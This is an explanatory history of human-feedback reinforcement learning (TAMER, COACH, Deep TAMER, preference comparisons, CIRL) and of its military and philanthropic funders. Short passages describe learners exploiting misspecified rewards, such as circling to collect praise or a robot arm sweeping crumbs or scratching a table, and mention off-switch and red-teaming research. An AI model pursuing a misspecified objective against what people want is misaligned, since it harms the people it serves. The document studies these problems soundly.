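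### Two keys and a game of Tetris

In *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone of the University of Texas at Austin introduced a method called "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement" (TAMER). They extended it to faster tasks in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A person watches the software act and presses one key for "good" or another for "bad". The software learns to predict these ratings and always takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

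In the simplest version, the prediction is a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot f$, where $f$ describes what an action would change. After each rating $h$, the software adjusts the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot f)\,f$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the rating and the prediction, and $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move each time.

Suppose the software is playing Tetris and drops a piece that leaves one new hole and makes the tallest column two squares higher. All weights start at zero, so it predicts a rating of 0. The trainer presses "bad", which counts as −1. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the weight for holes becomes −0.1 and the weight for height becomes −0.2. The software would now predict −0.5 for the same kind of drop and −0.2 for one that leaves no hole and adds one square of height, so it picks the second. The real version used 22 features, including the height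 of every column.

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer has already thought ahead. Someone who calls a Tetris move bad is usually thinking of the trouble it will cause several pieces later. The software therefore does not have to work out which of a hundred earlier moves led to a lost game, which is a large part of why it learns quickly.

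When a task moved too fast for a person to rate each action, Knox and Stone spread each rating over the actions from the previous fraction of a second, based on how long people take to react.

Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, used TAMER to train software to play Tetris. By the third game, the software cleared an average of about 66 lines. The fastest comparable learner without a trainer had needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. The trainers had done two practice runs first, so the three games understate the human effort. TAMER also stopped improving early, while the best automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

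The second test was Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With 19 trainers, TAMER did better over the first five attempts than a standard algorithm tuned for performance over 20 attempts. After that, the two did about equally well.

### Did DARPA fund TAMER?

DARPA paid for at least part of the work. Both papers credit its "Bootstrap Learning program", a name Oblinger's slides use interchangeably with "Bootstrapped Learning". Both also credit the National Science Foundation, through a grant for early-career faculty in 2008 and a graduate fellowship in 2009. The acknowledgments do not give amounts, so DARPA's share is unknown.

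It is less clear whether the programme prompted the idea. DARPA was describing the programme two years before the first TAMER paper, and Oblinger, like Knox and Stone, wanted people without technical training to be able to teach software. But he was mainly interested in much richer teaching, with language, sketches and lessons that built on each other, and two keys for "good" and "bad" cover very little of that. Knox and Stone's own examples were civilian, such as self-driving cars and financial investment.

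SRI's contract does not settle the matter either, because the released copy leaves out the subcontractors' names. Under the contract, SRI would build its first course around RoboCup, the robot football competition, and Stone had published on RoboCup before. This is only weak evidence that his laboratory was on SRI's team, because many groups worked on robot football.

### When the same step earns praise or blame

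TAMER assumes that a trainer will always give the same action the same rating, apart from noise. Knox and Stone doubted this and suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

They asked online workers to train the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. For two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green, some saw an adequate dog that took a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the best path. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and people rated it by whether the dog had improved. On a scale from −50 to 50, the first step of the detour averaged +9.8 from people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the adequate dog and −10.8 from those who had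 seen the good one.

The researchers built an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), around this finding. They modelled a rating as the advantage of an action, or how much better it is than what the learner usually does:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward the learner can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following its policy $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward it can expect if it follows the policy from the start. Suppose the bad, adequate and best paths are worth 1, 5 and 10. For a dog that nearly always takes the bad path, the adequate path has an advantage of about +4, which falls to about −5 once the dog has learned to take the best path.

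COACH does not learn a reward function. It uses each rating $f$ to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Praise makes an action more likely, and blame makes it less likely. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$, the probability of the action, keeps frequent actions from gaining too much because they are rated more often. A decaying record of recent actions lets one rating affect several of them.

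MacGlashan and colleagues then taught five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, each in under two minutes. To teach one of them, they trained the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lure it to a cylinder, and rewarded it for arriving. Afterwards it went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned three of the five behaviours but neither of the two that built on earlier lessons. One of the researchers did all the training, so the result is weak evidence of how well an ordinary owner would do.

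The robot also exposed a flaw in TAMER. The team taught the robot to stay still near the ball by giving it many quick rewards. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, it drove off. Mild praise can work as a punishment because TAMER lowers its estimate if it predicts a rating of 5 and gets a 1.

The conference version of *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* adds a simulated comparison. When the ratings depended only on the action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When the ratings measured improvement, COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs never succeeded in 100 attempts. Each method did better when the ratings matched its assumptions about how people give feedback, so the dog experiment is a stronger argument for COACH than the simulation.

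COACH is short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", and MacGlashan and colleagues showed that it converges if the ratings follow the advantage formula. But in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH could behave sub-optimally even with that kind of feedback. They proved that a modified version converges. Michael Littman worked on both the original and the modified version.

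The earlier version of the COACH paper lists no funders. The funding note in the conference version lists NASA, the National Science Foundation and the US Department of Agriculture as supporters of a Washington State University laboratory where part of the work took place. None of these is a military agency, but the team also included people from Brown, North Carolina State and a company called Cogitai, and the note doesn't cover their funding.

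### The Army learns to bowl

TAMER's weighted sums work when someone has already picked sensible features, but they don't work on raw images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the sum with a neural network. Three of its four authors worked at the Army Research Laboratory, and the fourth was Peter Stone.

The team trained software to play the Atari game *Bowling* from the screen alone. Two frames contain 51,200 pixels, far too many for a network to learn to interpret from a few minutes of human ratings. So before collecting any ratings, the team trained part of the network to compress the two frames into 100 numbers and rebuild the frames from those numbers. Human ratings then had to train only the small part that used the 100 numbers to predict a rating for each action. The software also stored every rating and kept learning from old ones while it waited for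 the next.

Deep TAMER applied each rating to actions taken 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. The long window suited bowling because trainers tended to wait and see how many pins fell.

Nine people each trained the software for 15 minutes, giving around 1,000 ratings per session. On average, the software outscored its trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine people trained it to play better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time, and standard deep reinforcement learning had scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training. The team tested only *Bowling*, a game where people can easily judge a result that they would struggle to produce.

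Warnell and colleagues gave no military example, saying only that they were interested in situations where fast training is critical. They contrasted their method, Deep TAMER, with the comparison-based method of Christiano and colleagues, which relied on a simulator running about 10 million steps during training. Deep TAMER needed a few thousand steps and could run on a laptop. This difference matters more to an army that wants to train a robot in the field than to a company with a data centre.

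Deep TAMER shows how an acknowledgment can mislead. It lists the National Science Foundation, Intel and two arms manufacturers, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, as supporters of Stone's laboratory, but does not mention the Army, which employed most of the authors.

### Training a prosthetic arm

Pilarski and colleagues used live ratings to train a prosthesis controller in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011). A myoelectric prosthesis responds to electrical signals from the user's muscles. These signals vary from person to person, so a controller that its user can train is attractive.

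Pilarski and colleagues treated the person's feedback as an ordinary reward to maximise over time. A learner trained this way may earn more by going in circles and collecting praise than by finishing the task, but MacGlashan and colleagues still counted the prosthetic arm as a success for the approach. The approach's main limit was that the controller learned only while someone was giving feedback. That is fine for fitting an arm to its owner, but Christiano and colleagues thought it infeasible for tasks that take thousands of hours of practice.

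The team worked at the University of Alberta in Canada. Its funders are unconfirmed. They could have included the military even though the research had a medical purpose, since DARPA was paying for research on prosthetic arms in the same period.

### Picking the better run

Researchers in France turned to comparisons because of their work in swarm robotics, in which many small, cheap robots work together. It is hard to write a reward function for one robot, because the goal concerns what the whole group does, and it is also hard to demonstrate the behaviour.

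*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) collects comparisons in a loop. The robot shows a behaviour, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, the software updates its estimate of what the expert likes, and the robot uses that estimate to find a new behaviour to show. The team wanted to avoid simulators, partly because simulating a swarm takes disproportionately more computation as the swarm grows. They tested the method on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots, but not on a swarm.

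In the follow-up, *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) tried to ask the expert fewer questions. The expert compared each complete new run with the best run so far. To describe a run, the software sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and recorded the share of time spent in each, so no engineer had to supply features such as "distance from the wall". The software then scored a run $u$ as $w \cdot u$, with weights $w$ that fitted the expert's past answers.

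Many different weights fit a handful of answers, and the method uses this uncertainty to decide what to show next. It looks for the run with the highest value of

$$EUS(u) = E_w\left[\max(w \cdot u,\; w \cdot u^*)\right]$$

where $u^*$ is the best run so far and the average covers all weights that fit the answers. The maximum appears because the expert will keep whichever run is better.

Suppose only two sets of weights remain, equally likely, and both score the current best run at 6. A cautious new run would score 7 under either set. A riskier one would score 10 under the first and 2 under the second. The cautious run has the higher average, 7 against 6. But if the risky run scores only 2, the expert can keep the old one, so showing the risky run is worth (10 + 6) / 2, or 8, and the software shows that one.

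APRIL fits two sets of weights, one as if the expert had preferred the new run and one as if they had not, and roughly estimates how likely each answer is. Averaging over every possible set of weights would take too long.

The 2012 experiments used simulations instead of robots and a program instead of a human expert. One task was Mountain Car, and the other was a cancer treatment in which the software set a drug dose for each of 12 months. The program preferred, for example, the treatment that ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity. The policies were tiny neural networks with 37 and 397 adjustable numbers. In both tasks, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to match Abbeel and Ng's inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert demonstration that APRIL did not have. Their method took two rounds to reach that level on the cancer task and about seven on Mountain Car.

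Cheng and colleagues (2011), a group in Germany, compared single actions in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*. Their software tried each possible action in a situation, followed its current policy to the end, and ranked the actions by their outcomes. One test was an easier version of the same cancer problem, with four possible doses over six months. Fürnkranz and colleagues extended this approach in 2012. The approach shows that reinforcement learning can work with rankings in place of numerical rewards, but the rankings came from simulated outcomes, so it is further from RLHF than Akrour's work.

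Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), at Oregon State University, came closer to the later format by comparing pairs of short runs that began from the same situation. Christiano and colleagues, who modelled their own clips on these queries, say the method assumed that the person had a target policy in mind and preferred whatever came closest to it. The target was a linear function of hand-chosen features. The answers were synthetic, generated by the same statistical model that the software used to interpret them. This favours the method, because real people may not choose as the model assumes.

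Daniel and colleagues (2014), in Germany, asked a person to score single attempts at grasping an object, so their work strictly belongs with ratings. To reduce the number of questions, they asked only when the learned reward function was uncertain. This way of choosing questions influenced later work more than the question format did. Christiano and colleagues used a rough version of it and found that it sometimes made results worse.

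### Comparing the funders

In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the funding is unknown. It does not mean that the paper names nobody.

| Paper | What the software learned from | Country | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, 2008 | Live ratings | US | DARPA, National Science Foundation |
| Knox and Stone, 2009 | Live ratings | US | DARPA, National Science Foundation |
| Pilarski and colleagues, 2011 | Live ratings | Canada | Unconfirmed |
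| MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017 | Live ratings | US | NASA, National Science Foundation, Department of Agriculture (for one laboratory) |
| Warnell and colleagues, 2017 | Live ratings | US | Army (as employer); National Science Foundation, Intel, Raytheon, Lockheed Martin (for Stone's laboratory) |
| Daniel and colleagues, 2014 | Ratings of single attempts | Germany | Unconfirmed |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Comparisons of whole runs | France | Unconfirmed, probably European Union |
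| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Comparisons of whole runs | France | European Union, French National Research Agency |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2011 | Rankings of actions | Germany | Unconfirmed |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012 | Rankings of actions | Germany | Unconfirmed |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Comparisons of short runs | US | Unconfirmed |

The European Union's money for the 2012 French paper came through Symbrion, a swarm robotics project that paid for Akrour's position. Symbrion probably supported the 2011 paper too, though the evidence is weaker than a funding acknowledgment. The project ran from 2008 to 2013, and one catalogue entry for the 2011 paper carries the keyword "symbrion". Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2013), in *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, also used the project to introduce a talk on the same line of research.

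The idea that comparisons were a European speciality fits well with where the research was done. Four of the five papers on comparisons or rankings came from France or Germany, while most of the work on live ratings was American. The evidence from funding is thinner, since it comes from one paper with confirmed sponsors and another with probable ones. No military funder appears among the comparison papers, but this is weak evidence that the military didn't fund them, because most of their funders are unconfirmed.

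Before any of these papers appeared, DARPA had also paid for something very like comparisons, the 2007 foothold corrections for LittleDog. Akrour and colleagues cited that work as an example of inverse reinforcement learning. They added a person who judges whole behaviours and never has to point out the right answer.

The 2012 Oregon paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli matters most for the funding question. Christiano and colleagues took their way of asking people for preferences from that paper and their basic approach from Akrour's work. As an American university group, the Oregon researchers could have had money from the National Science Foundation, a military service's research office, DARPA or a combination of these. If their sponsor was military, the method behind RLHF drew on one line of work funded by European civilian agencies and another funded by the Pentagon.

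## What has safety-motivated philanthropy paid for since 2015?

Safety-motivated philanthropists have mostly paid for people, including professors, doctoral students and the staff of a research centre at Berkeley. Teaching machines what humans want was one of their first interests, and some of the money went to researchers whom DARPA had also funded. They were less interested in robots, and their recent grants are more often for work on language models. They publish their grants, and often their reasons for making them, so they are easier to study than the sponsors of the 2012 papers on comparisons.

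### Elon Musk's $10 million

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. DeepMind's founders and AI research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the letter. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

The institute planned to spend about $6 million of this on a first round of grants. Nearly 300 applicants sent in proposals, which went through two rounds of review before a panel decided the awards in late June. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that staff at Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell, and an adviser, Dario Amodei, read first-round proposals. They concluded that $6 million would leave good ones unfunded, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

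The Future of Life Institute announced about $7 million for 37 teams in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Its later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the figure at $6.5 million. Some teams may have received less than the recommended amounts listed in the announcement, but this is a guess. The $7 million included $1.5 million for a policy centre that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom would run jointly with Cambridge, and about $450,000 for workshops, a conference and teaching. The remaining sum, roughly $5 million, was for the other 32 teams, whose subjects included trading software and autonomous weapons.

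The terms of the grants discouraged some applicants. The institute had to distribute Musk's donation evenly over three years, which made shorter projects awkward to fund. It also capped university overheads at 15% and told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had better odds. Several applicants told GiveWell they were thinking of withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds. GiveWell suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason the winners did relatively little work on deep learning. In hindsight, this looks like a significant gap, because both the 2017 method for learning from comparisons and RLHF for language models train deep neural networks.

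GiveWell disclosed that its staff had ties to several applicants, often through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. One applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. GiveWell thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already in AI safety, but it was a partner in the programme, so it was not a neutral judge.

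### Three projects on human values

GiveWell picked out three projects on learning what humans value, led by Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), Russell and Evans both worked on improving inverse reinforcement learning.

Russell, who had posed the problem of IRL in 1998, received $342,727. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces his proposal for a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of IRL, in which a person and a robot play one game. The robot's only aim is to satisfy the person, but it doesn't know at first what the person wants. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person, not to drink coffee itself. The person may also do better by teaching the robot than by doing the task as usual, whereas ordinary IRL assumes that demonstrations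 show the best way to do the task.

Russell also wanted to allow for human limits. A machine would be wrong to conclude that people don't care about curing cancer just because nobody has done it.

Russell already had the idea when he applied to the institute for funding, so the institute did not suggest it. He received the money before he and his colleagues published the full model in 2016, so the funding may have sped up or expanded the work.

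Evans, at Oxford, received $227,212 to work on a related problem (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Owain Evans*). Most IRL algorithms assume that people choose the best plan for getting what they want. If someone leaves a tax return until the last night, such an algorithm might infer that they prefer to do it then. Evans and colleagues set out to model biases and false beliefs together with preferences, so that software could recognise this behaviour as procrastination. They planned to check the software's inferences against people's own judgments about what they prefer.

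Evans's team also used philanthropic money to write an online textbook on IRL, partly to attract programmers and mathematicians to AI safety. Andreas Stuhlmueller, who worked with Evans, planned to teach from it at a DARPA summer school in August 2016.

Christiano proposed that a machine act on a prediction of what its human operator would have done if consulted, which is not IRL in the usual sense. This was meant to replace having a person approve every decision, a way to keep a machine safe that gets slow and expensive as the machine becomes more capable. He noted that the prediction could be wrong and that the operator might have to oversee decisions too complex to understand unaided. The second problem applies equally to ratings and comparisons, since a person who understands neither of two results can't usefully compare them. Christiano later led the 2017 paper on preference comparisons,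 but his 2015 award is not evidence that the institute paid for that paper.

Brian Ziebart, who led the taxi study, also won an award, for work on making software predict more cautiously when new data differ from the data it learned from. For example, a model that has learned taxi routes only from dry days might have to predict where drivers will go in snow. Many methods would predict confidently, as if past patterns still held. Ziebart proposed preparing for the worst case that still fits the past records, which would make the predictions less confident. This resembles his earlier approach of assuming as little as possible beyond the data, but it is not reward learning.

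### What the first grants achieved

DARPA could check whether LittleDog had crossed a board at the required speed, but Open Philanthropy had no such test for the 2015 grants. When it reviewed them after a year and a half, it said success was hard to assess because their main purpose was to help a field grow.

Open Philanthropy's staff tried to estimate what would have happened without its money. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. Judging by the first-year reports, six of these seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Amodei had also argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and staff thought these would probably have failed in the first round without him. Four of the ten won grants.

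The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy thought it had probably had little effect on these totals, since the programme would have gone ahead anyway. It was also surprised at how little many projects cost. Several three-year projects averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost.

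Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers were presenting their work as AI safety in proposals while carrying on with research they would have done anyway. It did not say which projects it had in mind. If it was right, philanthropy helped pay for some of the papers that thank the institute but did not influence what they were about.

There were also signs that this philanthropy influenced government funders. The National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the institute's open letter, and he argued that one of its calls for proposals should include similar language. Open Philanthropy came to think that academics like Russell had more influence over such calls than it had expected. It also wondered whether publicity around the grants had encouraged DARPA's programme on explainable AI, but it had no specific evidence. DARPA could easily have started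 it for its own reasons, since soldiers also need to know when to trust a machine's advice.

### The centre at Berkeley

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, under Russell's leadership. His partners included the Berkeley roboticists Pieter Abbeel, who had worked on apprenticeship learning and LittleDog at Stanford with DARPA support, and Anca Dragan, who studied human-robot interaction (HRI).

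The proposed research was broader than robotics. One possible topic was value alignment through IRL, using sources such as text and video as well as demonstrations. Another was how to define goals that depend on vague terms such as "health". A robot nurse, for example, would need a way to decide whether a patient who sleeps badly but feels fine is healthy. Researchers might also study how human values fit together, how people's inconsistency affects what a machine can learn from them, and how to make trade-offs between people. None of this required a particular robot, and Open Philanthropy set no performance target.

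Its main argument was that a centre would help build the field by making AI safety easier for researchers to learn about, letting those already in the area spend more time on it, and giving the subject a firmer place within mainstream AI. It also said that successful philanthropic efforts to build new fields had very often created academic centres. This is weaker evidence that centres help than it may seem, because one would also need to know how often funders created them in fields that never took off.

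The case also rested heavily on Russell himself. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic as focused on the risks it cared about. It considered him a good communicator, and his reputation could make the subject respectable to colleagues who might otherwise dismiss it.

Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. His other funding was far less than that, and most of it was already committed or soon would be. It included about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was strong and a decision was months away, so Open Philanthropy went ahead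 without waiting.

Russell was receiving military funding from DARPA and safety-motivated funding from Open Philanthropy at the same time. Open Philanthropy mentioned the DARPA money only when explaining how much more funding Russell needed, and did not say what DARPA was paying for.

### Did the centre meet the forecast?

Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that, after two years, the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have what at least one relevant technical adviser considered a reasonably good reputation in the field. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so the centre would probably need other money to reach the spending target.

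The score for this forecast is hard to find. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that Open Philanthropy staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and had judged 382 of them true and 361 false, but these totals do not show how the Berkeley forecast turned out. Staff usually score a prediction when they consider renewing a grant, and Open Philanthropy renewed the Berkeley grant in January 2021, so they had probably scored the forecast by then.

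Indirect evidence suggests that the forecast came true. An outside estimate from late 2018 put the centre's 2019 budget at around $3 million, comfortably above the target, although 2019 was the year after the deadline. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, reports in *Center for Human-Compatible AI* that Open Philanthropy recommends the centre as one of the highest-impact organisations working on AI alignment. This does not show what any technical adviser thought in August 2018, but the forecast required only one adviser with a reasonably good opinion of the centre.

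Even a correct forecast would be weak evidence that the research was useful. Open Philanthropy could raise the centre's spending by giving it more money, and Open Philanthropy's own advisers would judge the centre's reputation. Prieto also points out that the person who makes a prediction usually scores it, which could bias the score.

The renewal was more than twice as large as the founding grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* reports a grant of $11,955,246 over five years to expand research and student training. Between the two grants, Open Philanthropy gave the center $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*.

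More money reached the centre through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate organisation that could hire staff and buy equipment for it. Open Philanthropy gave the initiative $250,000 for machine learning engineers, $705,000 for two further years of collaboration and $1,126,160, mainly for a computing cluster. Acknowledgments in papers that relied on those engineers or computers might name the initiative, the centre or neither, so they could easily understate Open Philanthropy's support.

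The centre depended heavily on this one funder. *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, lists over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022, and about $900,000 in total from the two other philanthropic funders it names, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds. On these figures, Open Philanthropy gave about 95% of the three funders' total.

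### Robots with the wrong objective

Open Philanthropy made its clearest investment in robotics in October 2017. Its *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes two gifts totalling $1,450,016 to support Dragan and Sergey Levine, another Berkeley professor, for four years. Each would spend about 20% of their time on the project, with help from four graduate students.

They planned to start with objective misspecification, which means giving a robot a goal that differs from what people want. They were interested in both obvious results, such as the table-cleaning arm that sweeps crumbs onto the floor, and subtle ones. A subtler case would be an arm that cleans well but presses a little too hard because nobody included scratches in the reward function, a problem the owner might not notice for months.

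DARPA's teams had also run into this problem, as with Crusher's terrain costs. They treated a bad reward function as an obstacle to building a working machine, while Levine and Dragan were to make it their subject of study.

Unlike researchers in DARPA's robotics programmes, Levine and Dragan could change their focus during the four years and had no government tests to pass. Open Philanthropy wanted technical progress, but it also wanted to draw leading researchers into AI safety and give younger ones a route into the field. A student who learned to work on these problems and later joined another laboratory would count as a success even if the original project failed.

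The funding averaged about $363,000 a year, enough to support a small group. Many of the 2015 projects received $60,000 a year, which might barely have paid for one student.

Abbeel received separate funding the following year. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,145,000 over three years for him and Aviv Tamar to study generative models, which produce new examples resembling the data they learned from, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*. A robot could use such a model, for instance, to generate pictures of an action's predicted result, which a person could check before the robot moved. Abbeel and Tamar hoped to make systems more robust and easier to interpret. Their plans covered classifiers, reinforcement learning and imitation learning, in which a machine copies demonstrations. Imitation learning is the closest of these to human-preference learning, but the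 stated aim was to understand a machine's decisions rather than to infer people's goals.

Dragan's laboratory, InterACT, was still receiving support more than seven years after the first gifts. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records a gift of $775,000 in February 2025. A companion grant of $59,400 went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy described the laboratory's aim as helping "AI agents" to work with, around and in support of people. That description could apply to software agents as well as robots.

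### Money through the National Science Foundation

Open Philanthropy has also paid for research through a public agency. It co-funded Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a National Science Foundation programme on the safety of systems that rely on machine learning, such as robots and self-driving cars. A laboratory with one of these awards might acknowledge only the National Science Foundation, and a reader would then not know that philanthropic money helped pay for the research.

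The two funders' shares of the cost are unconfirmed, as is the share of the awards that went to robotics. Philanthropy paid for part of the programme, but it would be wrong to count the whole programme as philanthropic support for robotics.

### From robots to language models

The table compares eight of Open Philanthropy's awards to Berkeley.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Average per year | Stated subject |
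|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5,555,550 | $1.11 million | Launching the centre |
| October 2017 | Levine and Dragan | $1,450,016 | $0.36 million | Misspecified objectives in robots |
| November 2018 | Abbeel and Tamar | $1,145,000 | $0.38 million | Generative models |
| November 2019 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $200,000 | $0.10 million | Students and postdoctoral researchers |
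| December 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt | $1,111,000 | $0.37 million | Robustness, value learning, combining preferences |
| January 2021 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $11,955,246 | $2.39 million | Research and student training |
| February 2025 | Dragan's InterACT laboratory | $775,000 | Unconfirmed | AI agents that work with people |
| May 2025 | Steinhardt's laboratory | $2,587,634 | $0.86 million | Computing |

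Together the awards come to $24.8 million. Only the 2017 gifts, about 6% of the total, were explicitly for research on robots. The share that reached robotics was probably higher, because Abbeel and Dragan belonged to the centre and InterACT works on human-robot interaction. Some of this research used robots as a setting, but Open Philanthropy could pursue its interest in AI risk without them.

A 2019 grant went to Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy on AI safety. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* lists value learning and "aggregating preferences" among the subjects his students could work on. Combining preferences matters when people disagree, and a chatbot with many users has to deal with far more disagreement than a household robot used by a few people.

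Steinhardt's 2025 grant was more than twice the size of his 2019 grant and was for computing rather than students. In *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*, Good Ventures says only that the laboratory would use the grant for research related to AI safety. Experiments on large language models are a likely use, since they need a lot of computing power.

Other grants from 2025 have clearer subjects. Open Philanthropy gave another Berkeley team $739,866 for a test of how well AI does software engineering, and $100,000 went to a summer course in red-teaming, or attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants from mid-2025 includes $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for AI, $20,000 in prizes for a competition on language model agents, and almost $3 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI. These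 examples are too few to measure the share of money going to each subject, but they fit a move away from robots and towards language models and policy.

The Future of Life Institute has also broadened its giving. It announced a $25 million programme of grants and fellowships on existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes that could end or permanently damage civilisation. Some of its more recent grants pay for public communication about AI, including digital content from a film and television company.

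Newer funders now support AI safety research too. In March 2025, Adams reported in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* that Schmidt Sciences had chosen 27 projects for a $10 million programme on the basic science of AI safety. That is an average of about $370,000 a project, slightly more than Russell received from the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

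## What did laboratories produce with both kinds of money?

Researchers at Berkeley used military and philanthropic money to study how a robot should act when it doesn't know exactly what a person wants. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modelled this problem as a two-player game. The paper's acknowledgments list both a DARPA programme and the Future of Life Institute. Later work studied off switches and badly written reward functions, some of it with a similar mix of funders. Most of this work was theory or simulation, and the funders of many related papers are unconfirmed.

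### One paper, two kinds of sponsor

DARPA supported cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) through its Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery (SIMPLEX) programme. The paper's acknowledgments also list a contract from the Defense Sciences Office, which is part of DARPA, so the two entries may describe one award. The money may have been part of the DARPA funding that Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers, held in 2016. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not explain how CIRL, a game between a person and a robot, related to scientific discovery.

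The Future of Life Institute's support is easier to explain, because Russell had proposed this kind of game in his 2015 application for its money. The acknowledgments also list the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but Open Philanthropy recommended the centre's founding grant two months after the first version of the paper went online in June 2016, so that grant cannot have prompted the idea. The other supporters were the National Science Foundation and Berkeley Deep Drive, a university centre for research on self-driving cars.

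### A game with one secret

A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot, who share one reward function. Only the human knows what it is. Formally, the game is a list of ingredients:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, r\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of possible situations, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions available to the human and the robot. $T$ gives the probability of each next situation, given the current one and both players' actions. $\Theta$ is the set of preferences the human might have, and $r$ gives the reward for any situation and pair of actions under preference $\theta$. $P_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting situation and of $\theta$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

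For the table-cleaning arm, $\theta$ might represent how much its owner cares about a spotless table compared with unbroken glasses. The owner knows $\theta$ from the start, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. At every step, both see the situation, act, and observe what the other did, and both receive the same reward.

These rules give the owner a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without requiring either. The owner gets a better helper by making their wishes clear, and the robot earns more reward by working out those wishes.

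Games in which each player has private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen. CIRL is easier because the only private information is $\theta$, the person's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single planner can solve the game by tracking $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, which comes to 500 for 100 arrangements of the table and five possible preferences. They also proved that the robot can play optimally using only the current situation and its beliefs about $\theta$, rather than the full history.

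The proof assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their strategies before the human learns $\theta$. A manufacturer can't program a robot's owner, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such coordination is infeasible in reality.

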